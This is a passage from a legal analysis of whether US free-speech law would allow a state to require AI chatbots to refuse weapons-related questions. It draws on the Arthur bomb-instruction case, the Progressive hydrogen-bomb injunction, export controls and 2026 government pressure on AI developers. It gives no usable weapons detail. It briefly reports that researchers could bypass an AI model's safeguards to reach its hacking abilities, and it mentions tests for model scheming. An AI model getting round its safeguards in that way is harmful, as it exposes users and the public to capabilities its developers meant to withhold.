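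The comparison is persuasive for Arthur, who gave a man individual advice on defending his own house, but weaker for the statute as a whole. Paragraph (B) also covers handing a would-be attacker a printout that he could have found in a library, in which case he did not lack the means. The Justice Department had concluded in 1997 that such material was easy to find. The majority treated the teaching as necessary without asking how much it added to what the recipient could already learn, although the statute does not require prosecutors to prove that it added anything.

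The other dispute was over state of mind. Aiding and abetting requires intent to further the crime, whereas paragraph (B) requires only knowledge of someone else's intent. Agee called this "a distinction without a difference" for First Amendment purposes, because a person who knowingly gives an attacker the method helps him regardless of what the helper hopes will happen. He added that neither the Supreme Court nor the Fourth Circuit had limited the category to speakers with specific intent. The Fourth Circuit had left the question open in *Rice*.

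The nearest earlier authority was a 1969 ruling in which the Seventh Circuit upheld a similar ban on weapons training for use in civil disorders, but it discussed the question in a single paragraph, and the law there also mentioned intent. *Arthur* therefore carries weight as the first appellate decision on section 842(p)(2)(B), though it binds only the federal courts of the Fourth Circuit. The court held that the law's unconstitutional applications, if any, were too few to justify striking down the whole law, so a later defendant whose own speech deserved protection could still bring an as-applied challenge.

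### "Such person" and the timing of knowledge

At oral argument, Arthur's lawyer argued that speakers who give bomb-making information to a large audience would have to withdraw it or risk prosecution if they later learned that one member planned an attack. Agee replied that the speaker must have that knowledge when teaching or distributing the information. If someone sends a book on bomb-making to ten people and one of them later announces a plan to use it, the sender has committed no offence under paragraph (B).

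The statute's wording also suggests that the speaker must have someone specific in mind. Paragraph (B) forbids giving the information "to any person" while knowing that "such person" intends a crime. The government argued that general publication fits better under paragraph (A), which has no such wording but requires intent. In a footnote, Agee called this "a good point" but expressly declined to decide it. The restriction to particular recipients is therefore a strong suggestion, unlike the timing rule, which was part of the court's answer to the challenge.

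If later courts accept both points, a publisher would not violate paragraph (B) merely by knowing that some of its thousands of readers are probably dangerous. A tutor who keeps teaching after a student reveals a plan would violate it, because each new lesson is a new act done with knowledge of the plan.

### Gregory's dissent

Judge Roger Gregory dissented and would have struck the paragraph down. He agreed that the government could punish conduct like Arthur's but argued that the statute's language covered far more. Courts have read the definition of "explosive" to include gasoline and, in one case, methane released into the air. The law also covers information that relates only "in part" to making or using an explosive, which, read literally, could include a physics lecture on energy.

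Everything then depends on the knowledge requirement, which Gregory thought too weak. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that a defendant deliberately avoided learning the truth. He imagined a professor who lectures on combustion after receiving a letter from someone with violent plans, or after noticing a listener whose T-shirt suggests a taste for violence. The publisher of a demolition manual might receive a warning about one prospective reader. Neither the professor nor the publisher wants anyone to commit a crime, but each might face prosecution for going ahead.

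The T-shirt would give the professor grounds for suspicion at most, and Agee rejected similar classroom examples as fanciful because they ignored the knowledge requirement. The letter is harder to dismiss because, if it named a plan and its writer then attended the lecture, the professor would know something about a particular recipient. The law has no exception for information with an obvious educational purpose.

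Gregory's more general point was about people who never go to court. Speakers know their own intentions, so they can reliably stay within a law that requires intent. They cannot be sure of a listener's intentions, so a cautious person will say less than the law allows, for fear that a prosecutor or jury might later mistake suspicion for knowledge. Agee answered that knowledge must be hard to prove, since in 26 years this appeared to be one of the first prosecutions under the paragraph. But prosecutors could have brought few cases for other reasons, such as choosing different charges, and the small number is little evidence of how many people kept quiet.

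Gregory also disagreed that the speech was integral to crime. In his view, that category covers words that are themselves the means of committing an offence, such as an extortionist's threat, and teaching may make a bombing easier without being equivalent to it. He noted that in the established examples the speaker has to intend the crime. He quoted *United States v. Hansen*, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on encouraging illegal immigration, in which the Court said, "Speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act has no social value". A lecture by someone who intends no crime may have a great deal of social value.

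Finally, he objected that the law restricts facts that are already public. Punishing someone for sharing them burdens the speaker but leaves the listener free to look elsewhere. This objection is stronger against a general ban than against paragraph (B), because a person who has announced an attack may lack the skill or confidence to use public material without a teacher.

### Doubts about knowledge since *Arthur*

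Five weeks after *Arthur*, another panel of the Fourth Circuit described the law of aiding and abetting in terms closer to Gregory's. *United States v. Al-Timimi*, decided on 9 January 2026, concerned an Islamic lecturer in Virginia who had urged a group of men to go abroad, train with a militant group and fight, days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The court overturned all his remaining convictions because he had encouraged crimes in general terms but had not helped anyone to commit them, and because his advice was too vague about time and method to count as incitement.

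The *Al-Timimi* panel relied on *Hansen* for the rule that solicitation and aiding and abetting both require intent to bring about a particular unlawful act. It did not discuss *Arthur* when it stated this rule. The two results are compatible, since Arthur gave one man detailed instruction and Al-Timimi gave none. *Al-Timimi* also did not involve a statute under which knowledge is enough, and one panel of the court cannot overrule another. But a defendant who argues that the First Amendment requires intent can now cite a second Fourth Circuit opinion.

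Daley reported on the day of the decision that Arthur's lawyer would seek en banc review, a rehearing by the court's full bench. Anyone relying on the panel's opinion would need to check the outcome of that request and of any petition to the Supreme Court.

### What follows for a duty to refuse

Section 842(p) punishes speech made with a guilty state of mind. It does not require anyone to screen customers, restrict the sale of textbooks or build a filter. A publisher of demolition manuals who asks readers nothing about their plans commits no offence unless the publisher wants them to commit crimes or knows that a particular reader will. A refusal mandate, by contrast, would make an AI company withhold the information from everyone in advance.

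*Arthur* gives a state little help in defending such a mandate. The majority upheld paragraph (B) because its knowledge requirement keeps it from punishing innocent teaching. Agee wrote that a person who shares bomb-making information "without knowledge of the recipient's illegal motives remains protected by the First Amendment". A company challenging the imagined statute would quote that sentence to defend answering the chemistry student and the novelist, who have no illegal motives, and the anonymous user, whose motives are unknown.

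Paragraph (B) would apply, however, if a human employee read the message from the user who announced an attack and typed out the instructions, as long as the planned attack was a federal crime of violence. Whether it applies when a chatbot answers depends on what the company knows about its users, and *Arthur* did not involve a speaker whose replies are automated.

Under the timing rule, a company that discovers an attack plan after its chatbot has answered would not be liable under paragraph (B) for the earlier answer, but it would take a serious risk by letting the chatbot continue to teach the same user. That gives companies a reason to cut off users they have identified as dangerous. It may also give them a reason not to look for such users, because a company that never reviews conversations learns of fewer plans. The rule that deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge limits this incentive,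 but ordinary failure to monitor is not necessarily deliberate ignorance.

To stay close to *Arthur*, a state could forbid companies from giving weapons instructions to users they know are planning violence. Such a law would largely repeat the federal offence. If the state also penalised companies for failing to notice a plan, that penalty would require only negligence and would lack the knowledge requirement in paragraph (B), on which the majority relied.

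## Weapons secrets, licences and official pressure before release

Section 842(p) punishes people for what they have already taught or distributed. A government can also act before publication, by asking a court to forbid it or by requiring a licence. Courts call both measures prior restraints and treat them with more suspicion than punishment after publication.

A writer who risks punishment can still publish and then defend the decision before a jury, after the public has read the work and the court can see what harm followed. A prior restraint, or order not to publish, keeps the work from the public, and a judge or official has to predict the harm. Officials also have a reason to err towards forbidding publication, because people may blame them for a disaster that follows it but rarely for an article that never appeared. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court described preventing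 such restraints as the chief purpose of press freedom, but it allowed for a few exceptions, such as an order against publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

A refusal mandate is not necessarily a prior restraint, because the imagined statute would penalise a company after its chatbot had answered. The company might install a filter to avoid the penalty, but a publisher that cuts a risky chapter for fear of a lawsuit does much the same. Requiring companies to get state approval before releasing a model would be a prior restraint, as would an injunction against a class of answers.

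### The Pentagon Papers and the film censors

The leading modern case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), concerned the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions in Vietnam. The Nixon administration tried to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing it, and the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. The majority agreed only on a short unsigned statement that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lawyers usually take the test from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, which would allow the government to block publication only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice White, who joined that opinion, added that he could uphold criminal convictions for publishing on facts that would not justify blocking publication.

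Stewart's test is harder to meet than strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the ban on material support for terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

Courts are somewhat more tolerant of licensing schemes if they include procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme anyway. The Court required a censor to go to court and prove that a film is unprotected, and allowed only a brief delay before a judge rules. Other cases require clear standards, so that an official cannot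 refuse a licence on a whim.

Content-neutral permit rules face fewer demands. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for large park gatherings that lacked the *Freedman* procedures, though it still required adequate standards and access to court review. An agency that licensed chatbots according to whether they answer questions about explosives could not easily rely on *Thomas*, because it would be judging the answers by their subject.

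### The hydrogen bomb article

An American court has stopped the press from publishing weapons information in only one well-known case. In February 1979 a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, was about to print an article by a freelance writer, Howard Morland, on how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check for technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

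The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, quotes the Act's definition of "restricted data", which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The definition would seem to cover a weapon design worked out by an AI model. Disclosing such data is an offence if the person has reason to believe it will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and the Act allows the government to seek an injunction.

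The magazine argued that the facts in its article were already public and that other countries had them or could get them. The government answered that some of the concepts were new, and that even public facts could be dangerous once someone had selected and combined them. The physicist Hans Bethe stated in an affidavit for the government that the public literature did not reveal the article's design concepts.

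Judge Robert Warren accepted most of the government's case. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources, and that it explained the bomb as a whole more fully and accurately than any earlier publication. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and get the weapon sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. As an example, he described how French physicists in the 1930s left a step out of their equations for a nuclear chain reaction. The step later seemed elementary, but nobody noticed the omission for about a year.

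He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. He compared Morland's technical passages to the troop movements in *Near*, and saw no plausible reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy. His main argument was the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but that mistake could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it could help to bring about a nuclear war, which could not be undone.

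This argument would justify too many restrictions on speech if a judge ignored probability. Any sufficiently terrible outcome would outweigh any loss of speech, however unlikely the article was to cause it. Warren did find that publication would cause direct and immediate harm, but the harm he identified was that some countries might develop the weapon faster, which would not necessarily lead to war.

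Warren was reluctant to issue what he believed would be the first order of its kind in American history. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the parties to settle and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, but the mediation did not go ahead. He then issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a full trial.

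In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper called the *Press Connection* published a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same material as Morland's article. The government then abandoned the case. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October. *The Progressive* ran the article as its cover story in November.

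The case left little precedent, because a trial judge's ruling binds no other court and no appeal court reviewed this one. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The case also shows that an order against one publisher cannot stop other people from assembling the same facts.

Warren's point about combining scattered facts is still useful to a government, because much of what a chatbot does is combine such facts. But a state defending a refusal mandate would have trouble applying his point to explosives, because the Justice Department found in 1997 that complete bomb-making instructions were easy to get, and a single bomb does far less harm than Warren feared. Biological weapons could cause harm closer to the scale he feared, but Congress has not passed an equivalent of the restricted-data rule for biology.

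### Technical data as an export

Export law also requires people to get permission before sharing certain information. Two sets of federal rules apply to technical information as well as hardware. One covers weapons, and the other, the Export Administration Regulations, mainly covers civilian items with military uses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An engineer in Ohio may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled process to a colleague from abroad.

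The constitutional objection is fairly weak when a company advises a foreign manufacturer, because the licence mainly regulates trade, but much stronger when the "export" is a lecture or web page that foreigners might see. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit avoided the problem by reading the arms rules narrowly, so that they covered only data directly related to a listed weapon. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know or have reason to know that the recipient intended the prohibited use. Like paragraph (B) of the bomb-making law, this reading protects people who share dual-use information without knowing of a harmful plan, although "reason to know" is a lower standard than knowledge.

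The rules also generally exempt published information. Stagg, a law firm, challenged the arms rules because it feared prosecution if foreigners attended its presentations or opened material on its website (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2020). It argued that the rules gave licensing officials discretion without any standards to limit it. The trial court ruled for the government, but only after interpreting the rules as requiring no licence to republish information already in the public domain. The encryption cases of the 1990s, which concerned computer code, raised similar objections to licensing.

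The first export rule on AI models, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, also made an exception for publication. It restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of the most powerful models, but Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

Because of these exemptions, export law hardly affects the chemistry student, whose questions any published textbook could answer, though it might affect unpublished detail. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses a suggestion by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that an individual AI answer could count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. On that theory, which no court has adopted, federal law would already require AI companies without a licence to withhold some answers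 from foreign users.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models in a new way. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and reach their hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company shut off all access late that evening.

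Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that such letters are fairly common for sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

The statutory basis was doubtful. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, so it does not explain a restriction on a Canadian software company. It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown points to three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which Commerce treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access,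 which suggests that they did not already cover it.

Commerce could argue that access exposes a model to distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites existing rules that complicate this argument. The rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

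If the First Amendment protects access to a model's answers, the letter also had serious constitutional problems. It set no public standard for getting a licence and did not require the government to justify itself promptly to a judge. It also cut off harmless conversations along with dangerous ones. The government would reply that it was controlling a hacking tool rather than restricting what people could read.

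No court ruled on these positions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. Three days later Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion then dropped its case.

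The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says the US lifted the controls after Anthropic had added safeguards. In effect, the government obtained stronger safeguards in under three weeks, without a law requiring them and with few internal checks. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of Commerce's export bureau told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

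### The executive order and the September accord

The letter came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary review. Under the order, developers of the most capable models can give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. According to a history of the order in Lawfare, its opponents worried that voluntary review could become licensing in practice.

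The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. An analysis in Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed one without a statute and predicted that courts would quickly block an attempt. That prediction did not account for the approach Commerce took with its June letter. Commerce claimed authority under an existing export statute and got what it wanted before any judge ruled.

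On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this and that it was a short-term step towards wider release. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

Outsiders know little about the review system that followed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still could not establish which models the framework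 covered or who had seen it.

The administration and the industry went further on 29 September, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president, which is also voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

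### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may try to persuade a company to withhold speech, but they may not coerce it into doing so. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers. The NRA alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, she told executives at Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also issued letters urging insurers to reconsider their ties with such groups.

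The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether she has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. None of these factors is decisive, and a threat can be implicit.

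The GPT-5.6 request is the closest of the 2026 arrangements to coercion. Commerce had forced a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier, so OpenAI could guess what might happen if it refused even a polite request. It complied while objecting to the process. But no threat to OpenAI has become public, and its objection would also fit a commercial decision it disliked. A challenger would need the private messages between officials and OpenAI to show coercion.

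The challenger would also have to show that officials wanted to suppress speech. The NRA's case was clear on this point because Vullo allegedly disliked its advocacy. The government's reported concern in June was hacking ability, which is not a viewpoint, although a demand to withhold particular answers would be closer to suppressing speech. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* records speculation that the government had another motive and was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. That speculation is not proof, but evidence that officials had used export controls to punish Anthropic for its views would support a separate claim of retaliation.

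The September accord looks safer under *Vullo* because the companies signed openly and a safety team or an auditor does not itself prevent anyone from receiving an answer. That could change if the January standards specify what models must refuse and officials hint at penalties for leaving the accord. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who control a company's route to market can extract concessions, which could come to include limits on speech. The secret review framework cannot be assessed without its text.

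Even a good claim might never reach a court, because AI companies depend on the government's goodwill and may prefer not to sue. Users could sue, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to official pressure on social media platforms because the plaintiffs could not trace the platforms' decisions to that pressure. The novelist would face the same difficulty, since Anthropic and OpenAI already trained their models to refuse some requests before the government asked for anything. Damages are uncertain too. After the NRA's case returned to the Second Circuit, the court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

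### Reviewing a model and censoring a text

Supporters of mandatory review argue that it differs in kind from the film censorship in *Freedman*. A censor decides whether the public may see a finished work, while a reviewer tests what a model can do before it has produced most of its answers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 about a California bill on frontier models, argues that weights are not expression because no human writes them or can read them. On this view, a rule against releasing a model that can help to cause mass casualties resembles a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. Mark and Scher similarly think that tests for scheming or power-seeking concern a model's conduct, and that a licensing scheme built on them could survive with the proper procedures.

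The reply is that a language model's conduct is mostly producing text. An essay in Lawfare argues that these models have a clear claim to be pure speech, so restrictions on them would face strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher themselves accept that a test for biological-weapons instructions may be content-based, because an examiner has to read the answer and judge its subject. They also note that safety training can unintentionally change unrelated answers, so a licence condition aimed at weapons could alter what a model tells people about politics.

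The strength of the comparison with film censorship depends on what the reviewer tests. The comparison is weak if an agency checks whether a model can break into a computer network on its own, because the agency is examining a function. But an agency that checks whether the model will explain to a student why some compounds are unstable is deciding which explanations people may read. A licence conditional on refusing such questions would be a refusal mandate enforced before release, and would face the objections to both content-based laws and prior restraints.

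The problem is sharper for open-weight models, because the developer is publishing the model itself. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's recent decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for them. Judging by the case law, these protections would be published standards, a short deadline and a prompt hearing at which the government has to prove its case. The government could adopt them and keep its power to stop a dangerous release, although it might have to show a judge classified evidence about what the model can do.

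## Scholars' tests for when dangerous information loses protection

Even a licensing scheme with good procedures would need a rule about which information the government may suppress, and the Supreme Court has never set one for instructions. In 2002 Justice Stevens wrote that the Court had not yet considered whether the First Amendment protects speech that teaches people how to commit crimes. Legal scholars have proposed several tests, the most detailed of which is in Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). The paper considers murder manuals alongside chemistry textbooks, reports of software flaws and news stories about secret wiretaps.

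### What counts as crime-facilitating speech

Volokh's term "crime-facilitating speech" covers any communication that, intentionally or not, conveys information making it easier or safer for some listeners to commit a crime, a civil wrong, an act of war or suicide, or to get away with one. Speech can meet this definition and still deserve protection. Volokh tests proposed rules against a wide range of examples, because a rule that seems right for the murder manual *Hit Man* might also stop a newspaper from naming a website that hosts pirated films.

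He separates such speech from incitement by asking what a criminal needs: the desire to commit the crime, the knowledge to carry it out, and either confidence of escaping punishment or indifference to it. Advocacy mainly affects desire, usually slowly, and other people can argue against it. Information supplies the knowledge at once, and no counterargument can remove it. He therefore thinks instructions can be more dangerous than advocacy. He also sees no point in requiring that the crime be imminent, since bomb-making advice is at least as useful to a planner months before an attack as on the day before.

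Most of this information also has lawful uses, some of them easy to overlook. Engineers need to know about explosives, and detectives need to know how murderers avoid detection. Voters can judge a gun-control proposal better if someone shows them how criminals would get round it. Publicity about a weakness in a popular bicycle lock led the manufacturer, which had at first played the problem down, to offer free replacements. If experts are free to publish flaws in a security system and report none, the public has some reason to trust it. Other readers are curious, or enjoy imagining crimes they would never commit.

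### Why existing doctrine leaves the question open

Lower courts have disagreed about instructions, as the conflicting tax cases show. Volokh argues that strict scrutiny does not resolve the disagreement because "narrowly tailored" can mean two things. Under the stricter reading, a law may stop harmful uses of speech only if it leaves lawful uses largely alone. In 1957 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling material unfit for children, even to adults, and compared the law to burning down a house to roast a pig. Under the looser reading, a law may block some lawful speech if nothing narrower would work. The leading opinion in a 1992 case used this reading to uphold a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place.

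The imagined statute would fail under the demanding reading because it blocks the answer to the chemistry student. It might survive under the forgiving reading if the state could prove that no narrower rule would stop attackers. The majority in *Paxton* said that strict scrutiny should almost always be fatal, which supports the demanding reading, although the Court did not discuss the ambiguity.

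Telling judges to "balance" harm against value does not help much either, since the two have no common measure. Justice Scalia likened this to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Volokh also does not think courts should simply defer to legislatures. A legislature that passes a general law against aiding crime has usually not considered textbooks, and modern free-speech law exists largely because courts stopped accepting legislators' word about which speech is harmful.

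### The distinctions he tests

Volokh therefore looks for a dividing line within the category. The value of the speech helps only a little, because the First Amendment generally stops judges from ranking ideas by worth, and the Supreme Court has described scientific speech as equal in value to political speech. He would deny protection for lack of value only to information with almost no lawful use, such as a published list of other people's computer passwords.

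A test based on the speaker's state of mind looks more promising, but Volokh finds problems with requiring either knowledge or purpose. If knowledge were enough, the publisher of a chemistry textbook would risk liability once police reported finding a copy in a bomber's flat. Requiring purpose protects that publisher, but purpose is hard to prove, and jurors tend to infer it from a speaker's politics. For example, an article on growing marijuana looks more sinister if its author campaigns for legalisation. A purpose rule also leaves the material in circulation, because people without a criminal purpose can repost it. After prosecutors charged Sherman Austin over the explosives guide on his anarchist website, a Republican who despised Austin's politics reposted it so that the public could judge the prosecution. In *The Freedom of Speech and Bad Purposes* (2016), Volokh extended the criticism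 to other areas of free-speech law and concluded that purpose tests are on balance unsound.

The courts have not followed him on this point. The court in *Rice* based its decision on the speaker's purpose, and the Supreme Court's language in *Hansen* suggests the same approach. He also underrates an advantage of a purpose test that Judge Gregory stressed in his *Arthur* dissent, which is that speakers know their own aims.

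Legislatures commonly regulate products according to how much harm they can do, restricting machine guns more tightly than video recorders. Judges would find it harder to draw a constitutional line between serious and minor crimes. If courts allowed bans on bomb-making information, legislators would seek bans on information about making drugs, and then about breaking into computers. Volokh accepts that protecting dangerous information may lead to some deaths, as other constitutional rights do, and makes an exception only for catastrophes.

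The number of listeners matters more in Volokh's analysis, because it affects how much lawful speech a restriction would block. A publisher cannot keep a book from its few criminal readers without also keeping it from everyone else. But if a retired burglar tells a friend how to open a particular safe, knowing that the friend plans to rob it, punishing him deprives no innocent listener of anything. Volokh considers it irrelevant whether the burglar sincerely hopes the friend gives up the plan, because the advice has no use except in the crime.

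### Three exceptions

He ends with three situations in which speech that substantially facilitates crime should lose protection, whether the penalty is criminal or civil:

- **Known criminal listeners.** The speaker addresses one person or a few people, knowing that they are likely to use the information to commit a crime or escape punishment.
- **Almost no lawful use.** The information has virtually no noncriminal value even when published widely, as with passwords and social security numbers.
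- **Extraordinary harm.** The information could help to cause something like a nuclear or biological attack, with tens of thousands of deaths in a single incident. It loses protection even if it also has lawful value.

Volokh is confident about the exception for known criminal listeners and tentative about the rest. He is not entirely consistent about the state of mind that exception requires. His summary refers to knowledge, but in an earlier passage he describes a speaker who knows of the listener's plans "or is at least reckless" about them. The difference would matter to an AI company that had seen warning signs in a conversation and ignored them.

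The extraordinary-harm exception would have drawbacks. In 2001 scientists published a paper describing a form of mousepox, a disease of mice, that could overcome vaccination. The paper advanced research and made governments aware of a threat, but it also raised the possibility that someone might do the same with smallpox. Under the exception, a government could restrict such work to cleared researchers, who might then be slower to develop defences.

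Volokh would not ask courts to estimate how likely an attack is, because he thinks nobody can do so reliably. His approach is open to the same objection as Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" argument in the *Progressive* case. The requirement of substantial help partly answers that objection, because it excludes information that barely brings the catastrophe closer. Volokh doubts that even the hydrogen bomb article posed a serious danger, because any country with the industry to build the weapon probably had scientists who could work out the design.

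### Stating facts and changing a situation

In *Speech, Crime, and the Uses of Language* (1989), Kent Greenawalt, a legal philosopher at Columbia, distinguished assertions of fact and value from what he called situation-altering utterances. Saying that a bank closes at five asserts a fact, while promising to drive the getaway car or offering money for a murder creates a commitment or an incentive. Greenawalt thought that the reasons for free speech apply to assertions but hardly at all to promises, agreements, orders and most threats, which are ways of acting. He placed requests and encouragement in between and called them weak imperatives.

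Greenawalt's focus on changes in people's obligations and expectations explains why the law can punish a conspiracy long before any violence is imminent. It is less helpful with instructions, because a recipe changes what the listener is able to do. If increasing a listener's abilities were enough to make speech count as action, every useful lesson would qualify. Technical instructions are therefore mostly assertions of fact, and the reasons for free speech apply to them.

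That does not make them immune. Greenawalt thought a speaker who discloses facts simply to get a crime committed has little claim to protection, and Volokh lists him among the scholars who would distinguish speakers by their purpose. The two would therefore disagree about the retired burglar, who states facts and does not want the robbery to happen. Greenawalt wrote only a few pages about instructions, so applying his theory to a chatbot involves some guesswork.

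### Tests that would restrict more

Other writers would make it much easier for the state to restrict published instructions. Bakken, who argues that guides to making explosives aid and abet crime, draws on Justice Douglas's dissent in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), in which the Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for advocating revolution. Douglas would have protected their advocacy, but wrote that he would have had "no doubts" about punishing people who taught sabotage or the planting of bombs. The remark is striking from a judge so protective of speech, but he made it in passing, about conduct that was not before the Court, and he did not consider a book with lawful readers.

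Monica Schroth proposed a more definite rule in 2000. As Volokh describes it, a publisher would be liable if it was reckless about the risk that readers would commit crimes. She compared such a publisher to a security guard who gives an accomplice the combination to a safe. But the guard's one accomplice has no lawful use for the combination, while a manual may have thousands of harmless readers.

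A recklessness rule would also reach well beyond weapons. Mitchell (2023), in *First Amendment Speech Protections in a Post-Dobbs World*, considers a Californian who runs a website with advice on obtaining abortion pills and knows that some readers may use it in states that ban abortion. Mitchell argues for protecting the website, but a court that had accepted a recklessness rule for bomb manuals would need a principled reason to treat the website differently.

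### The loose reading of "integral to criminal conduct"

Governments can avoid all these tests by persuading a court that the speech is integral to a crime. Volokh's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception* (2016) objects to the circular reading of *Giboney*, under which speech is integral to a crime merely because it breaks the law being challenged. A federal court in Delaware had made the same point in *United States v. Matusiewicz* (2015), in an opinion quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

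Volokh proposes a two-step reading. First, the speech must cause, attempt or threaten some illegal conduct other than the speech itself. If it does, the government may restrict it, but only through a rule narrow enough to protect speech that informs or persuades people who will not break the law. Many courts apply only the first step.

The imagined statute fails the first step when applied to the novelist, because the only illegal act is the answer itself. The law in *Arthur* passes that step, and much of the limit on its reach then comes from its knowledge requirement. The instructor who teaches a customer with a declared plan falls within the 2005 exception for known criminal listeners. The majority's result in *Arthur* is therefore easier to defend than its argument that teaching is always necessary to the attack.

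The choice of charge can also distort the outcome. In an essay excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the law professor Ronald Krotoszynski writes about Henry II, the English king whose angry words supposedly led his knights to murder Thomas Becket. A prosecutor who doubted that the words were incitement could charge solicitation or conspiracy instead and face fewer constitutional obstacles. Krotoszynski argues that constitutional protection should not depend on which crime the prosecutor charges.

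### The four users and a biological weapons request

The table shows how the tests apply to the four users and to an unidentified person who asks for detailed help with a biological weapon, if the company counts as the speaker and knows what the user typed. Both assumptions could be disputed.

| Request | Volokh | Greenawalt | Recklessness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student asks why some compounds are unstable | Protected | Protected | Probably protected, since the risk is small |
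| Novelist wants realistic detail | Protected | Protected | Depends on how usable the detail is |
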